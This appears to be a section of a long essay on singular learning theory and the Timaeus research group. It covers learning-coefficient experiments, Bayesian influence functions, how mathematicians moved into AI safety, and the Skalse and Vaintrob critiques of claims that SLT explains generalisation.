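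The task suits the learning coefficient because its two kinds of solution differ greatly in complexity. A network that memorises has to store a table of p² answers, which is 9,409 entries when p = 97. A network that computes the sums can place the numbers around circles and combine their angles. This takes a few values for each number, so its storage grows only in proportion to p. If λ measures complexity, it should grow with p² for the first kind of network and with p for the second.

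Rimsky and Vaintrob estimated the LLC for networks that had learned to add and for networks trained on random tables, which can only be memorised. As expected, the estimates grew roughly linearly for addition and quadratically for the random tables. They also tracked the LLC during training. Baker reproduced that result and commented that SLT predicts a falling loss and a rising learning coefficient during a transition, and that "we see exactly this". He called the project the most beautiful verification of a theoretical prediction in his lifetime. He also cited the toy-model study by Chen and colleagues.

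The comparison between adding and memorising is stronger evidence than the rise in the learning coefficient during training. The comparison checks the estimator against a simple argument about storage, and the two results could easily have been alike. The rise is a weak test because the theory also allows the coefficient to fall. Baker notes that this happens in a second class of transition, where some other quantity rises, and that as far as he knew nobody could say which class was more common.

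Experiments convinced Baker that the theory was true of networks, but he cared whether it was true because of the mathematics. He hoped eventually to prove a theorem that limits how far a system's values can drift from those of the person it learned from, and he thought good experimental results without a theory could never provide one. Baker is only one reader, and an unusually mathematical one, but the theorems available to him at the summit had not been enough to convince him that the theory was true of networks.

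### A later result: Bayesian influence functions

By 2025 the collaboration was producing tools that depended less on the free energy formula. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) asked which training examples are responsible for a given behaviour of a network. An answer could help safety researchers trace an unwanted behaviour to the data that caused it.

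The direct way to measure how a training example affects a neural network is to remove the example, retrain the network and see what changes, but doing this for every example takes far too much computation. Statisticians have long used a shortcut called the influence function. It assumes the loss is bowl-shaped around the trained parameter and calculates how far the bottom of the bowl would move if one example counted for slightly more. The calculation divides by the curvature of the loss, which fails for neural networks because their loss has no curvature in many directions.

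Kreer and colleagues replace the single parameter with a posterior around it. Give each training example i a weight βᵢ, so that the posterior is proportional to φ(w)·exp(−Σ βᵢℓᵢ(w)), where ℓᵢ is the loss on that example. Let f be the loss on some test example, and write ⟨f⟩ for its average over the posterior. Differentiating gives

∂⟨f⟩/∂βᵢ = −Cov(f, ℓᵢ).

The covariance on the right is positive if the two losses tend to rise and fall together as w varies over the posterior. In that case, giving the training example more weight lowers the loss on the test example. The formula doesn't involve curvature, and researchers can estimate the covariance with the same kind of sampler they use for the LLC.

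The two solutions from the first worked example, K = w² and K = w⁴, show the difference. Suppose n = 10,000 and, near the quadratic solution, the training loss and the test loss each change by w. The curvature of the summed loss is 2n, so the classical influence has size 1/20,000, or 0.00005. The covariance is the variance of w under the posterior, which is also 0.00005, so the methods agree, as they should for a regular model.

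Near the quartic solution, where the model predicts w²x, the individual losses change by w² instead. At w = 0, their slopes and the curvature are both zero, so the classical formula gives zero divided by zero. Practitioners usually avoid this by adding a small constant to the curvature, but the formula then gives an influence of exactly zero. The covariance is the variance of w², about 0.000014, so the example has a small influence that the classical method cannot detect.

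Kreer and colleagues report that their method scales to networks with billions of parameters and matches or beats the best existing methods at predicting what happens when researchers retrain a network on altered data. Retraining is a good test because its results don't depend on SLT. But like the LLC, the method depends entirely on a sampler that nobody can check directly on a large network.

The derivation takes two lines of calculus, uses none of Watanabe's theorems, and does not involve λ. It follows SLT in studying the whole neighbourhood of a solution instead of a single point, but a statistician who had never heard of SLT might have found the same formula. The collaboration contributed a group of people who expected curvature to fail and already had a sampler that worked on large networks.

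### Recruiting

Academic ties brought Timaeus junior researchers more easily than senior ones. In early 2024 it had three core members, two research assistants and a research lead, and said its main bottleneck was a shortage of senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects. It had held a two-day programme for senior researchers after the Oxford conference, whose participants included academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan. Apparently, a professor could share his research agenda and his students with Timaeus without other professors following him.

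Baker is the recruit whose path is most clearly documented. In 2025 he co-authored *Embryology of a Language Model* with George Wang, Andrew Gordon and Murfet. The paper maps how groups of tokens separate from one another inside a small language model as it trains. The map shows the induction mechanism forming, along with a previously undescribed structure that the team called a "spacing fin", which seems to be involved in counting spaces.

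The field around Timaeus has stayed fairly small. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* estimates that between 10 and 50 people work on the subject full-time, and names only Hoogland. The estimate is rough. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) says that its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and are specialists in almost none of them.

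### Recognition beyond alignment

In the forum debates of 2023, Murfet and a critic of the theory agreed that SLT was obscure in academia, though they disagreed about much else. The hosts of Timaeus's first talks are consistent with this. Of the ten it listed, six were AI companies or organisations close to the alignment community, three were universities (Carnegie Mellon, Monash and Melbourne), and one was the Topos Institute.

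By 2026 SLT was somewhat better known. In January 2025 Hoogland and Murfet co-wrote a long paper on mechanistic interpretability with researchers from Harvard, MIT, Northeastern, Tel Aviv University and Google DeepMind. The paper brought SLT to the attention of most people who study the inside of neural networks, although many of them also belong to the alignment community. Windisch's course in Leuven is better evidence of interest outside that community, since it teaches SLT to mathematics students as part of statistics.

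Some newer papers on the LLC are also unfavourable. The 2026 study of two-parameter polynomial networks found that the estimator could be wrong by as much as 75%. Scrutiny of this kind suggests that people outside the original group are starting to take the method seriously. Such papers are still few, and most research that applies the LLC to language models has at least one author from Timaeus or Melbourne. Acceptance at ICLR and AISTATS shows that machine-learning reviewers consider the work sound, but it doesn't show that the method is widely used in the field.

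Apollo Research offers the closest, though imperfect, comparison for how Timaeus would have fared without its academics. Apollo, which studies deception in AI systems, launched in London in May 2023. It sought funding on the basis of its founders' earlier interpretability work and its plans for testing models, without a professor's research programme behind it. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), Apollo received $335,000 from regrantors in the second half of 2023, more than twice what Timaeus did, and Hubinger and Abramovitch gave to both. Apollo also did better in Tallinn's round that year. Alignment funders were evidently willing to fund a new organisation with no ties to a mathematics department. But Apollo was larger, already had about $2 million from other sources, and had founders known for research that safety funders could judge for themselves, whereas Hoogland and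 his colleagues wanted money to test a theory that few of those funders could follow.

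## Did mathematicians move towards alignment in return?

When the founders announced Timaeus in October 2023, they called SLT and developmental interpretability a "natural bridge" between alignment and established sciences such as mathematics and physics. They didn't want to wait for young people in alignment to grow into senior roles, so they planned to bring in established scientists by giving them concrete projects. They expected scientists to take an interest in alignment anyway as the risks became more visible, and hoped to influence when those scientists started and what they worked on.

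That expectation makes it hard to test the claim that SLT connected the two fields, because a mathematician who turned to AI after 2023 might have done so without SLT. Careers and conference programmes can still show which mathematicians moved towards alignment, how far they moved, and whether SLT led them there.

### Who changed subject

| Person | Earlier position | Later work | Changed subject? |
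|---|---|---|---|
| Edmund Lau | Doctoral student, Melbourne | Researcher at the UK AI Security Institute | Yes |
| Liam Carroll | Master's student, then independent researcher | AI safety researcher at the Gradient Institute | Yes |
| Will Troiani | Doctoral student, Melbourne and Paris | Geometry of programs | Partly |
| Simon Pepin Lehalleur | Postdoctoral researcher, Amsterdam | Geometry of SLT | Partly |
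| Chris Elliott | Visiting assistant professor, Amherst College | SLT for reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Susan Wei | Statistician, Melbourne | Bayesian prediction with transformers | No |

Lau's move may matter most. In 2023 he was a student and the first author of the paper that defined the LLC. By October 2025 he worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. AISI also funded *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), which contains a theorem from his Melbourne doctoral thesis. The other four authors gave Timaeus as their affiliation, and no author listed a university.

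Lau also helped lead the call for research in learning theory under AISI's Alignment Project, according to the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*. Resolution, an organisation that researchers from AISI and Timaeus founded in 2026, puts that project at £30 million. Lau, a former student of the Melbourne group, was helping to shape what a government asks learning theorists to work on, and this could draw in more mathematicians than his papers do.

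The Gradient Institute employs Carroll to build tools for AI safety assurance using SLT. This is weaker evidence that other institutions wanted the theory, because Timaeus pays part of the cost. Carroll had also worked as a research assistant at an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, where he used ChatGPT to simulate a music recommender, so he had other routes into applied AI.

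Troiani has kept closer to his original subject. He still works on linear logic and Turing machines, and now presents that work as relevant to AI safety.

Among people with a research record in another field, Elliott made the clearest change. His academic home page, *Chris Elliott*, describes research on quantum field theory using derived algebraic geometry, which is close to Murfet's old subject. In his résumé, *Chris Elliott Resume*, he reports 14 papers in mathematics journals and says he is moving into machine learning, with a particular interest in AI safety. He then led the work with Timaeus that extended SLT to reinforcement learning. His academic post was a visiting one, however, so he was not giving up a permanent position.

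Pepin Lehalleur lectured at the Amsterdam workshop in September 2023 and was still speaking on SLT in December 2025, so his involvement has been sustained, though he still asks an algebraic geometer's questions. Wei was the most established of the six in 2023 and had worked on SLT with Murfet since 2020, so Timaeus did not bring Wei to the subject. Murfet was the senior mathematician who changed careers, leaving academia in early 2025, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*.

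The careers of two people outside this circle suggest that mathematicians often move towards AI before they meet SLT, or without it. Sergio Estan Ruiz, a doctoral student at Imperial College London, leads a project on SLT and language models for a summer school on geometry and machine learning. He explains in *Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment* that he left pure mathematics through a master's-level thesis on topological data analysis, which studies the shape of data sets. Asvin G. finished a doctorate at Wisconsin in 2023 and worked in number theory and algebraic geometry. According to the Foresight Institute's *Asvin G*, he became a fellow at Anthropic in November 2025 and then joined Simplex, an AI safety organisation that uses a different theory, computational mechanics. SLT should have attracted an algebraic geometer like him, but his biography doesn't mention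 it.

### A planned course and a conference

The founders of Timaeus also aimed to pilot a course called "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety" at the University of Melbourne in late 2024, in the spirit of the mathematical methods courses that physics students take. It is unconfirmed whether the course ran, and Murfet left the university within months of the planned date.

In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Filan (2024) asked whether there would be more events like the 2023 summit in Berkeley, and Hoogland replied that events were part of the outreach strategy. He pointed to ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment that first met in the summer of 2024. Its organisers had put SLT on the programme alongside computational mechanics and agent foundations, the study of idealised reasoning agents.

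The second conference in the series, ODYSSEY, took place in Berkeley from 25 to 29 August 2025 and was free to attend. ILIAD expected more than a hundred people, who could propose and lead their own sessions. The organisers also planned proceedings, which would be useful to university mathematicians because they need publications. Reviewers would assess each paper, and researchers whose papers were provisionally accepted would give featured talks. The conference's website later linked to the submissions.

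Most of the people the organisers named when advertising ODYSSEY came from the alignment community. Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance* preserves a copy of the website, which lists 14 confirmed attendees. Only two are listed with a university, Simon DeDeo with Carnegie Mellon and Murfet with one he had already left. Six have no listed affiliation, so some of them may also be academics, and the list covers only a small part of the audience. ILIAD planned for 150 to 200 people at the third conference, in August 2026. The series was growing, but it covered so many topics that the growth can't be attributed to SLT.

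### Six weeks in Sydney

A better test came later in 2025, when the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute hosted a six-week focus period on the subject, from 3 November to 12 December. Murfet, Wei and Geordie Williamson, a pure mathematician at the University of Sydney, organised it. They wrote that many mathematicians want to contribute to AI safety but "lack a clear entry point". They wanted to work out guiding questions with experts from AI development and to gather some of the field's most interesting thinkers.

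The published programme has 30 entries, if Marcus Hutter's two-part lecture counts as one.

| Subject | Entries |
|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | 8 |
| Vanessa Kosoy's theories of agents and learning | 7 |
| Solomonoff induction and AIXI | 4 |
| Other subjects, introductions and discussions | 11 |

A talk on in-context linear regression, listed without a speaker or abstract, may also be about SLT, which would bring the number of SLT talks to nine. Even then, the organisers scheduled more talks on the two other bodies of theory combined than on SLT, their own field.

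Solomonoff induction predicts data by considering every program that could have produced them, with more weight on shorter programs. Hutter's AIXI extends this to an ideal agent that chooses actions to maximise its reward in an unknown environment. Hutter and the University of Waterloo's Cole Wyeth covered both. Kosoy lectured on learners for which every hypothesis is too simple to describe the real world, a case that the simplest theorems of SLT exclude. Kosoy handles it by working with sets of probability distributions instead of single ones.

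Six people gave the eight SLT talks: Lau, Troiani, Elliott, Pepin Lehalleur, Andrew Gordon and Rohan Hitchcock. All had already worked with Murfet or Timaeus. Well-known academics from outside this group, including the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the learning theorist Peter Bartlett, spoke about their own subjects. The programme therefore shows that SLT had helped to open a mathematics institute to AI safety. It doesn't show new mathematicians taking up SLT, though some may have been in the audience.

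The timetable was also odd for anyone who hoped to start with SLT. Pepin Lehalleur gave the introductory talk on the real log canonical threshold on 9 December, three days before the end and weeks after Troiani and Lau presented their research.

Several of the talks did offer problems that a mathematician could work on. Hitchcock, a doctoral student in Melbourne when Timaeus began, asked which neighbourhood of a trained parameter a sampler such as SGLD explores. He studied exit times, the time a random path takes to leave a region, and derived approximations for two special classes of loss function. This is probability theory, and it bears directly on whether researchers should trust LLC estimates. Lau and Pepin Lehalleur presented problems closer to geometry.

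### The shortest description of a singular model

Lau's problem starts with a sender who wants to transmit n data points as briefly as possible. Sender and receiver already share a model, such as a network architecture. The sender names one distribution p from the model, then sends the data in a code built for p, which uses −log p(x) for each data point x. The redundancy is the excess over a code built for the true distribution q:

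Rₙ = (length of the name of p) + Σ log [q(xᵢ)/p(xᵢ)].

A model usually contains infinitely many distributions, so the sender must choose from a finite grid. A finer grid has a point closer to q, which shortens the coded data, but its points need longer names. The best grid has a tolerance of about 1/n, measured by the average excess code length per data point. In a regular model, a rectangular grid of parameters with spacing 1/√n achieves this. It has about n^(d/2) points, so each name has length (d/2) log n, the same as the BIC penalty.

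In a singular model the rectangular grid wastes names, because many of its points make nearly the same predictions. Lau puts the grid points among the distributions instead, and gives shorter names to distributions that occupy more of the parameter space. If V(ε) is the volume of parameters within ε of a grid point, its name has length

log [total volume / V(ε)].

V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor, so with ε proportional to 1/n the redundancy is

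Rₙ = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded.

These are the complexity terms of Watanabe's free energy formula, and Lau reached them without a posterior.

The models from the first worked example, wx and w²x, show how the names differ in length. Let w lie between −1 and 1, and let the true function be zero. With 10,000 data points, the parameters within tolerance fill one hundredth of the range for wx and one tenth for w²x. Naming the zero function therefore takes log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, in the regular model, wx, and log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, in the singular model, w²x. With a million data points, it takes 10 bits in the regular model and 5 in the singular one.

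The grid point the sender picks depends on the data, which complicates the proof. Lau handles this by bounding the volume around that point between two volumes around q. To do so, he assumes that every distribution in the model gives every outcome at least some fixed positive probability. He also assumes that there are finitely many outcomes, that the data points are independent and that the model contains the true distribution. Text has a finite vocabulary, but its tokens are not independent, and no network reproduces the distribution of human writing exactly.

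In 2024, Murfet told AXRP that it was "simply wrong" to think of what the posterior prefers as roughly description length. He meant the number of symbols in a program, so his remark need not contradict the theorem, in which Lau's names are short when a distribution tolerates imprecise parameters.

Urdshals and colleagues then asked whether the same idea explains how far engineers can compress a network by rounding its weights. They argue informally that keeping the rise in loss below ε takes about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. They compare the volume of a rounding cell with the volume of the low-loss region, but ignore their shapes. Suppose a network has two weights and the rise in loss is K = w₁², so the second weight has no effect. For ε = 0.0001, the formula allows a square cell with sides of 0.1, but K reaches 0.0025 at the edge of that cell, which is 25 times ε. Rounding both weights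 equally uses bits on the second weight that are needed for the first.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the formula on Pythia, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints from throughout training, using models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of rounding intervals that kept the rise in loss below 0.5, and compared it with the estimated LLC. A linear fit had an R² of 0.98 over a large part of training, leaving out some checkpoints. This is encouraging because the compression test does not use the sampler, but both quantities rise during training, so a strong correlation is less surprising than it looks. The formula also makes the number of bits linear in λ, while the fit in the results section uses the number of intervals, which doubles with every extra bit. They acknowledge that the LLC estimates depend on the sampler's settings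 and are probably some way from the true values.

### What the learning coefficient leaves out

Pepin Lehalleur's closing talk in Sydney was about what statisticians could learn from geometry beyond λ. Two models can have the same λ but quite different geometry. For example, K = a⁴ + b⁶ and K = (a² − b³)² both have λ = 5/12 and m = 1, so at n = 10,000 the penalty λ log n is 3.8 for each. The origin is the only perfect solution for the first model, while the perfect solutions for the second form the curve a² = b³, which has a cusp at the origin.

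The leading terms of the free energy formula are the same in these cases, but Watanabe proved a more detailed expansion of the posterior whose smaller terms depend on finer features of the singularity. For the cusp, the integral of exp(−nK) has a main term proportional to n^(−5/12) and a second term proportional to n^(−1/2), which comes from the rest of the curve. The ratio of the second term to the main term shrinks only as n^(−1/12). Ignoring constants, this ratio is still 0.46 at ten thousand data points and 0.32 at a million. The integral for a⁴ + b⁶ with a flat prior has no such second term.

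Researchers have a practical reason to want the finer expansion. Gordon's two talks in Sydney were about susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a network respond to small changes in the data. Estimating them requires posterior averages of particular quantities, and λ alone doesn't determine those averages. Pepin Lehalleur thinks the full expansion will be important for giving such methods a sound basis.

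He also asked how the computation that produced the data shows up in the geometry of K, which SLT by itself does not explain. This question is closer to what alignment researchers wanted from the theory. In the coin game, "move right" and "go to the coin" are different computations, and a researcher would need to know how each one affects the geometry. Troiani and Murfet have a partial approach for Turing machines. They translate a machine into linear logic, where they can differentiate its code and study the effect of very small changes to it. They suggest that the geometry of K reflects the internal structure of a computation, though this is still a hypothesis for neural networks. If it does, a Bayesian posterior could favour some algorithms over others that give the same output.

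The last of Pepin Lehalleur's topics, jet schemes, is further from any application. A jet is a short piece of a path through parameter space, written w(t) = c₀ + c₁t + … up to the power t^k. One counts the conditions on the coefficients that make every term of K(w(t)) up to t^k vanish, then divides by k + 1. In simple cases the smallest such ratio is λ. For K = w², setting c₀ = 0 removes every term up to t¹, so one condition is divided by two, giving 1/2. For K = w⁴, the same condition removes every term up to t³, giving 1/4. Pepin Lehalleur calls this interpretation of λ "dynamical" because it describes how a parameter can move while staying nearly perfect, rather than describing volume.

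Murfet hoped that an extended SLT would help distinguish deep structure in a network from shallow structure. Pepin Lehalleur said he would largely sidestep the question of what his own topics imply about deep learning, though he called it important.

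## Did the forum accounts claim more than the mathematics proves?

Unlike Pepin Lehalleur, who could leave aside what his geometry implies about deep learning, the people who explained SLT on LessWrong had to address it because their readers wanted to know. Two critics thought these explanations claimed too much, though neither disputed Watanabe's theorems. In 2023 Joar Skalse denied that SLT explains why neural networks do well on new data. In 2025 Dmitry Vaintrob, who had worked with the theory, argued that its most successful experiments do not depend on singularities.

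### Skalse's polynomial

Skalse published his criticism on the Alignment Forum on 19 November 2023. He began with a puzzle. If someone fits a polynomial of degree 500,000 to 50,000 data points, it should predict new points very badly. Yet a network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, usually recognises new digits. Redundant parameters can't fully explain this, because the same network can often fit the training images together with random labels on the test images. It is therefore able to represent functions that generalise badly, and something must steer it away from them. Skalse called this its inductive bias, the tendency to pick some functions over others that fit the data equally well. (A commenter objected that polynomials, too, often improve as their degree rises past the point where they fit every example.)

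In the accounts Skalse was criticising, λ supplies the bias. Solutions with a low λ dominate the posterior, a low λ means few effective parameters, and few effective parameters mean a simple function, which should generalise well. Skalse denied that a low λ has to mean a simple function. His counterexample was a model with 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

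The only data point is x = 1, y = 1, so the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Most people would guess one of the simpler ones. Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged, and that the model would therefore favour it. The model is analytic and has redundant parameters, so SLT applies.

Murfet replied that he was not sure which function had the lower coefficient, and the example does not work as Skalse intended. If x⁴ is the true function and the inputs are spread out, the excess loss behaves like a sum of five squares, one for each coefficient of the polynomial: θ₁², (θ₂θ₃)² and so on, up to (θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅ − 1)². No parameter appears in two of the squares, so their learning coefficients add up. Each is 1/2, so λ = 5/2, and the other four functions have the same λ. When λ is equal, the preference depends on the multiplicity m,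 which is 11 for the constant function and 7 for x⁴, so SLT favours the constant.

A model with a single parameter makes Skalse's point properly:

f(x) = v² + (1 − v²)x⁴.

Every value of v fits the data point. The function is the constant 1 when v is 1 or −1, and x⁴ when v is 0. Near v = 0 the function changes only in proportion to v², so the learning coefficient λ is 1/4 for x⁴, compared with 1/2 for the constant. Let v be uniform between −1.5 and 1.5. Then v² is within 0.01 of 0 over a total length of 0.2, but within 0.01 of 1 over a total length of only 0.02. After seeing the data point, a Bayesian learner is therefore ten times as likely to have a function that close to x⁴ as one that close to the constant. The learning coefficients correctly predict this preference, but x⁴ is still an odd guess from one data point.

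In his first reply, Murfet accepted the general claim that one can build a model in which the function that looks simpler has the higher λ. Skalse was thinking roughly of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, which does not depend on the model. Murfet explained that λ instead measures how hard it is to refine an almost perfect parameter within a given model. The two men therefore agreed on the mathematics. Skalse later wrote in the thread that a function has no λ of its own, because λ depends on the architecture.

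### Does SLT leave out the map from parameters to functions?

Skalse's general argument was that a Bayesian learner's inductive bias comes from both the prior over parameters and the map that assigns a function to each parameter. He thought SLT "abstracts away from both" and so could not explain generalisation. He also called SLT's law for error on new data a "Bayesian sleight of hand", because it guarantees good results only relative to the biases already built into the model, which help only if they suit the problems people face.

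Patrick Forré (the thread spells his name Foré), a professor at the University of Amsterdam, was puzzled by this. He pointed out that λ is a function of the true distribution, the prior and the map, so SLT does take the map into account. The one-parameter model supports his point, since its λ values of 1/4 and 1/2 come directly from the v² in the formula.

Forré was right about the coefficient, but Skalse still had a point about the theorem, because the free energy formula holds for any value of λ. The special features of neural networks enter the analysis only when someone calculates or measures λ for a particular network and task.

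Skalse preferred an explanation based directly on the map from parameters to functions. He argued that the probability of getting a given function by picking a network's parameters at random falls exponentially with the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and that training by SGD is roughly like picking at random among the parameters that fit the data. He therefore rejected the common objection that SGD is not Bayesian learning. He also thought that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but that anyone who has to assume this no longer needs SLT.

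One commenter tried to derive part of the assumption within SLT. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generated the data, and the model has four. The spare neuron can be switched off in several ways, which leaves extra freedom and lowers λ. Data from a four-neuron network would leave no neuron spare, so data from the smaller network are easier to learn. Skalse answered that this helps only if small networks closely match the processes that generate real data, which is an assumption about the world that SLT cannot prove.

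### Two meanings of the generalisation puzzle

Murfet then separated two questions that people run together when they talk about the generalisation puzzle:

How can a model generalise well with far more parameters than it seems to need, when criteria such as the BIC suggest it should not?

(ii) Why do neural networks, among all such models, actually generalise well on the data people train them on?

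He thought SLT comes close to answering (i), but someone still had to check whether the infinite-data limit is appropriate, how the Bayesian error relates to the test error of a network trained by SGD, and whether Watanabe's condition on the variation of the loss holds in practice. He thought SLT was far from answering (ii), because an answer has to include something specific to neural networks. The theory had only a few such results: older ones on tanh networks, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and Aoyagi's work on deep linear networks. Nobody could say what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or what makes a data set "natural".

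Skalse agreed that this stated his criticism exactly and added a note to his post directing readers to it. He didn't find (i) very mysterious, since an ideal Bayesian would give some probability to every computable model.

Murfet still thought SLT made progress on (ii) by reducing it to narrower questions. For a parameter drawn at random from the posterior, the expected error on new data is about

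L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is the lowest loss available and ν, the singular fluctuation, is a second constant from Watanabe's theory. One can then ask why networks have low values of L₀, λ and ν on natural data. Skalse agreed that this reduction was relevant and non-trivial, but thought that studying the map would lead to an answer sooner.

They spent longer on what the explainers had led readers to believe. Carroll had titled one post "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor", and Hoogland had titled his "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick". Hoogland's post contained a chain of double arrows from complex singularities to fewer parameters, then to simpler functions, then to better generalisation. Murfet called Hoogland's title clickbait but defended the texts, which were more careful. In Carroll's post, for example, obeying Occam's razor meant obeying the free energy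 formula. Skalse asked whether his polynomial would then obey Occam's razor too. By that definition it would, as would the model that prefers x⁴, so the phrase cannot mean what most readers would take it to mean.

Murfet conceded the point about the readers, saying he had met people "at the Berkeley meeting and elsewhere" who believed that SLT had answered (ii), or who vaguely thought it showed more than it does. He called the criticism of the messaging fair. He said that, for the moment, he saw the value of SLT in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, where Skalse also expected it to be useful.

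Carroll was less apologetic. When he wrote his posts, hardly anyone knew about SLT, and he thought it better to catch readers' attention first and qualify the claims later. He also suggested that Skalse should have called his post a criticism of SLT's proponents, people like himself, because Watanabe states his theorems precisely and makes no such claims about deep learning. Skalse agreed that the theorems were true and non-trivial, and said he was criticising the importance people attached to them.

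The forum accounts suggested more than anyone had proved, though mostly through their titles and slogans. By the end of the thread, the group's leading mathematician and its main critic agreed that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise on natural data.

### The infinite-data limit

Skalse's other main objection was that SLT describes learning with unlimited data, whereas he wanted to know why networks generalise from relatively little. He saw no mystery in the unlimited case, which classical learning theory already covers with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a model can label in every possible way. If this number is finite, a learner that minimises its training error will almost certainly get as close as we like to the best error the model can achieve, given enough data.

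Forré thought λ gave a more satisfying answer than the VC dimension, which depends only on the set of functions and describes the worst case. If a network can fit almost any labelling of its training set, its VC dimension is too large to give a useful guarantee. The same network can have a small λ, which depends on the true distribution and describes the average case. Forré's reply improves on the classical result, but the law that the error is λ/n also holds only for large n, so it does not cover the small data sets Skalse had in mind.

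Skalse also doubted that the posterior would concentrate at the most singular points when the data are finite or the loss is not analytic. For example, the losses K = a²b² and K = min(a², b²) are both zero along two lines that cross at the origin, but only the first is analytic. With a and b ranging from −1 to 1, the table gives the share of parameters with K below 1/n that have both a and b within 0.1 of zero.

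| Data points n | K = a²b² | K = min(a², b²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 million | 55% | 10% |
| 1 trillion | 69% | 10% |

The share near the crossing approaches 100% for the analytic loss, though extremely slowly, but never rises above about a tenth for the other loss. Skalse did not mind SLT's assumption of an analytic loss by itself, since smooth functions can approximate ReLU. He worried about combining that assumption with infinite data, because an approximation that is good enough at any realistic n can still have a different limit.

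*My impression of singular learning theory*, a forum post from the first half of 2023, had asked what the limit adds. Computers store weights with finite precision, so one can count how many settings give each function. Simple functions tend to have more settings, which already favours them. The post's author argued in the comments that if generalisation depended on infinitely fine detail, networks should have got worse as engineers lowered the precision of their weights, and they had not. A defender of SLT replied that the theory also predicts which of several equally good parameters the posterior prefers. The author asked why that should matter when they all compute the same function, as they do for a²b². The defender's best answer was that training stops early, and a network that stops near the crossing is more likely to be nearly perfect.

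Murfet said he had often remarked that SLT "is not yet a theory of deep learning". He did not claim to have a theoretical answer to whether the limit is a good guide, and said it was a question for experiments. He found the toy model with pentagons and hexagons encouraging but left the question open for language models.

### Vaintrob's change of mind

One defender of SLT in Skalse's thread was evidently Vaintrob, since he mentioned joint work with Nina Rimsky. He thought realistic networks had enough data "to see approximate singularities in the learning landscape". The pair's hackathon project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, had made them more confident that SLT applied to real networks.

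By 2025 Vaintrob thought otherwise. In his note *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he accepted the free energy, the posterior and the LLC estimator as useful tools but objected to the assumption that singularities explain what these tools measure. In his view, the estimator measures what physicists would call a heat capacity, which is how the average loss responds to temperature. That quantity exists whether or not the loss is singular.

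He gave two reasons why it may differ from Watanabe's λ. First, in the worst case, the n needed to reach Watanabe's limit grows exponentially with the number of parameters, which is huge in modern networks. Second, a singularity has to be exact, and almost any small change to the loss destroys it.

The quartic solution from the first worked example shows how the second problem arises. Adding a slight curvature, so that K = w⁴ + 0.0001w², makes the solution regular and raises Watanabe's λ from 1/4 to 1/2. The posterior average of nK converges to λ as n grows, but it is 0.25 at ten thousand data points, 0.37 at a hundred million and 0.50 only at about a trillion. At any ordinary n, the estimator would return 0.25, which describes the posterior well at that n but is half the λ in the theorem.

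In this case, though, the nearby singularity w⁴ does explain the measurement. Vaintrob recognised that his general arguments were therefore not decisive, and looked for cases where no singular approximation would work.

### Modular addition and low-rank matrices

His first case was modular addition, the task he had studied with Rimsky. Other researchers had analysed it with mean field theory, a method from physics in which each neuron responds to the average effect of all the others. According to Vaintrob, their analysis goes roughly as follows:

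1. Each hidden neuron has its own row of input weights. To a first approximation, Bayesian learning draws every row independently from one fixed distribution.
2. A single neuron's output is a poor guide to the answer, but the errors of many independent neurons largely cancel when the network adds them up.
3. Each neuron adds about the same amount to the free energy, so the total grows in proportion to the number of neurons.
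4. That amount is an integral over the whole distribution of rows, and is not in general a rational number.

In SLT, λ is always rational, because it is the smallest of a set of fractions (h + 1)/(2k). More importantly, no single point dominates the posterior in this analysis. Most of the free energy comes from the number of ways to draw the rows, as in a gas, where the positions of individual molecules hardly matter. Vaintrob reports that experiments with a Bayesian sampler confirmed the predictions. The analysis holds as long as n is smaller than an exponential in the number of neurons, which covers any practical data set.

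The second case was the factorisation of a matrix into two smaller ones, where SLT has some of its strongest theorems. A matrix's singular values (the name is unrelated to singularities) measure how strongly it acts in different directions. If some of these values are exactly zero, the factorisation has a singularity, and SLT gives its free energy for large n. The formula is accurate once n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero value, so it requires a clear gap between the values that matter and zero.

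Vaintrob says that the weight matrices of trained networks have no such gap. Most of their singular values follow a power law, with the i-th value close to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. With α = 0.4 and a thousand values, the hundredth is 0.158 and the next is 0.4% smaller. Keeping the first hundred and setting the rest to zero discards nearly half of the sum of squares. Choosing the cutoff according to n does not help much. At n = 100 the cutoff falls near the 316th value, and the 200th through 500th values are all within about 20% of it, so hundreds of values are neither large nor negligible.

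He concluded that the singular approximation doesn't even give the right power law for the free energy, and called this case "particularly damning". The lack of a gap makes the conclusion plausible, but he left out most of the calculation and promised a fuller version. He also admitted that factorising one matrix may be a poor model of how a whole network learns.

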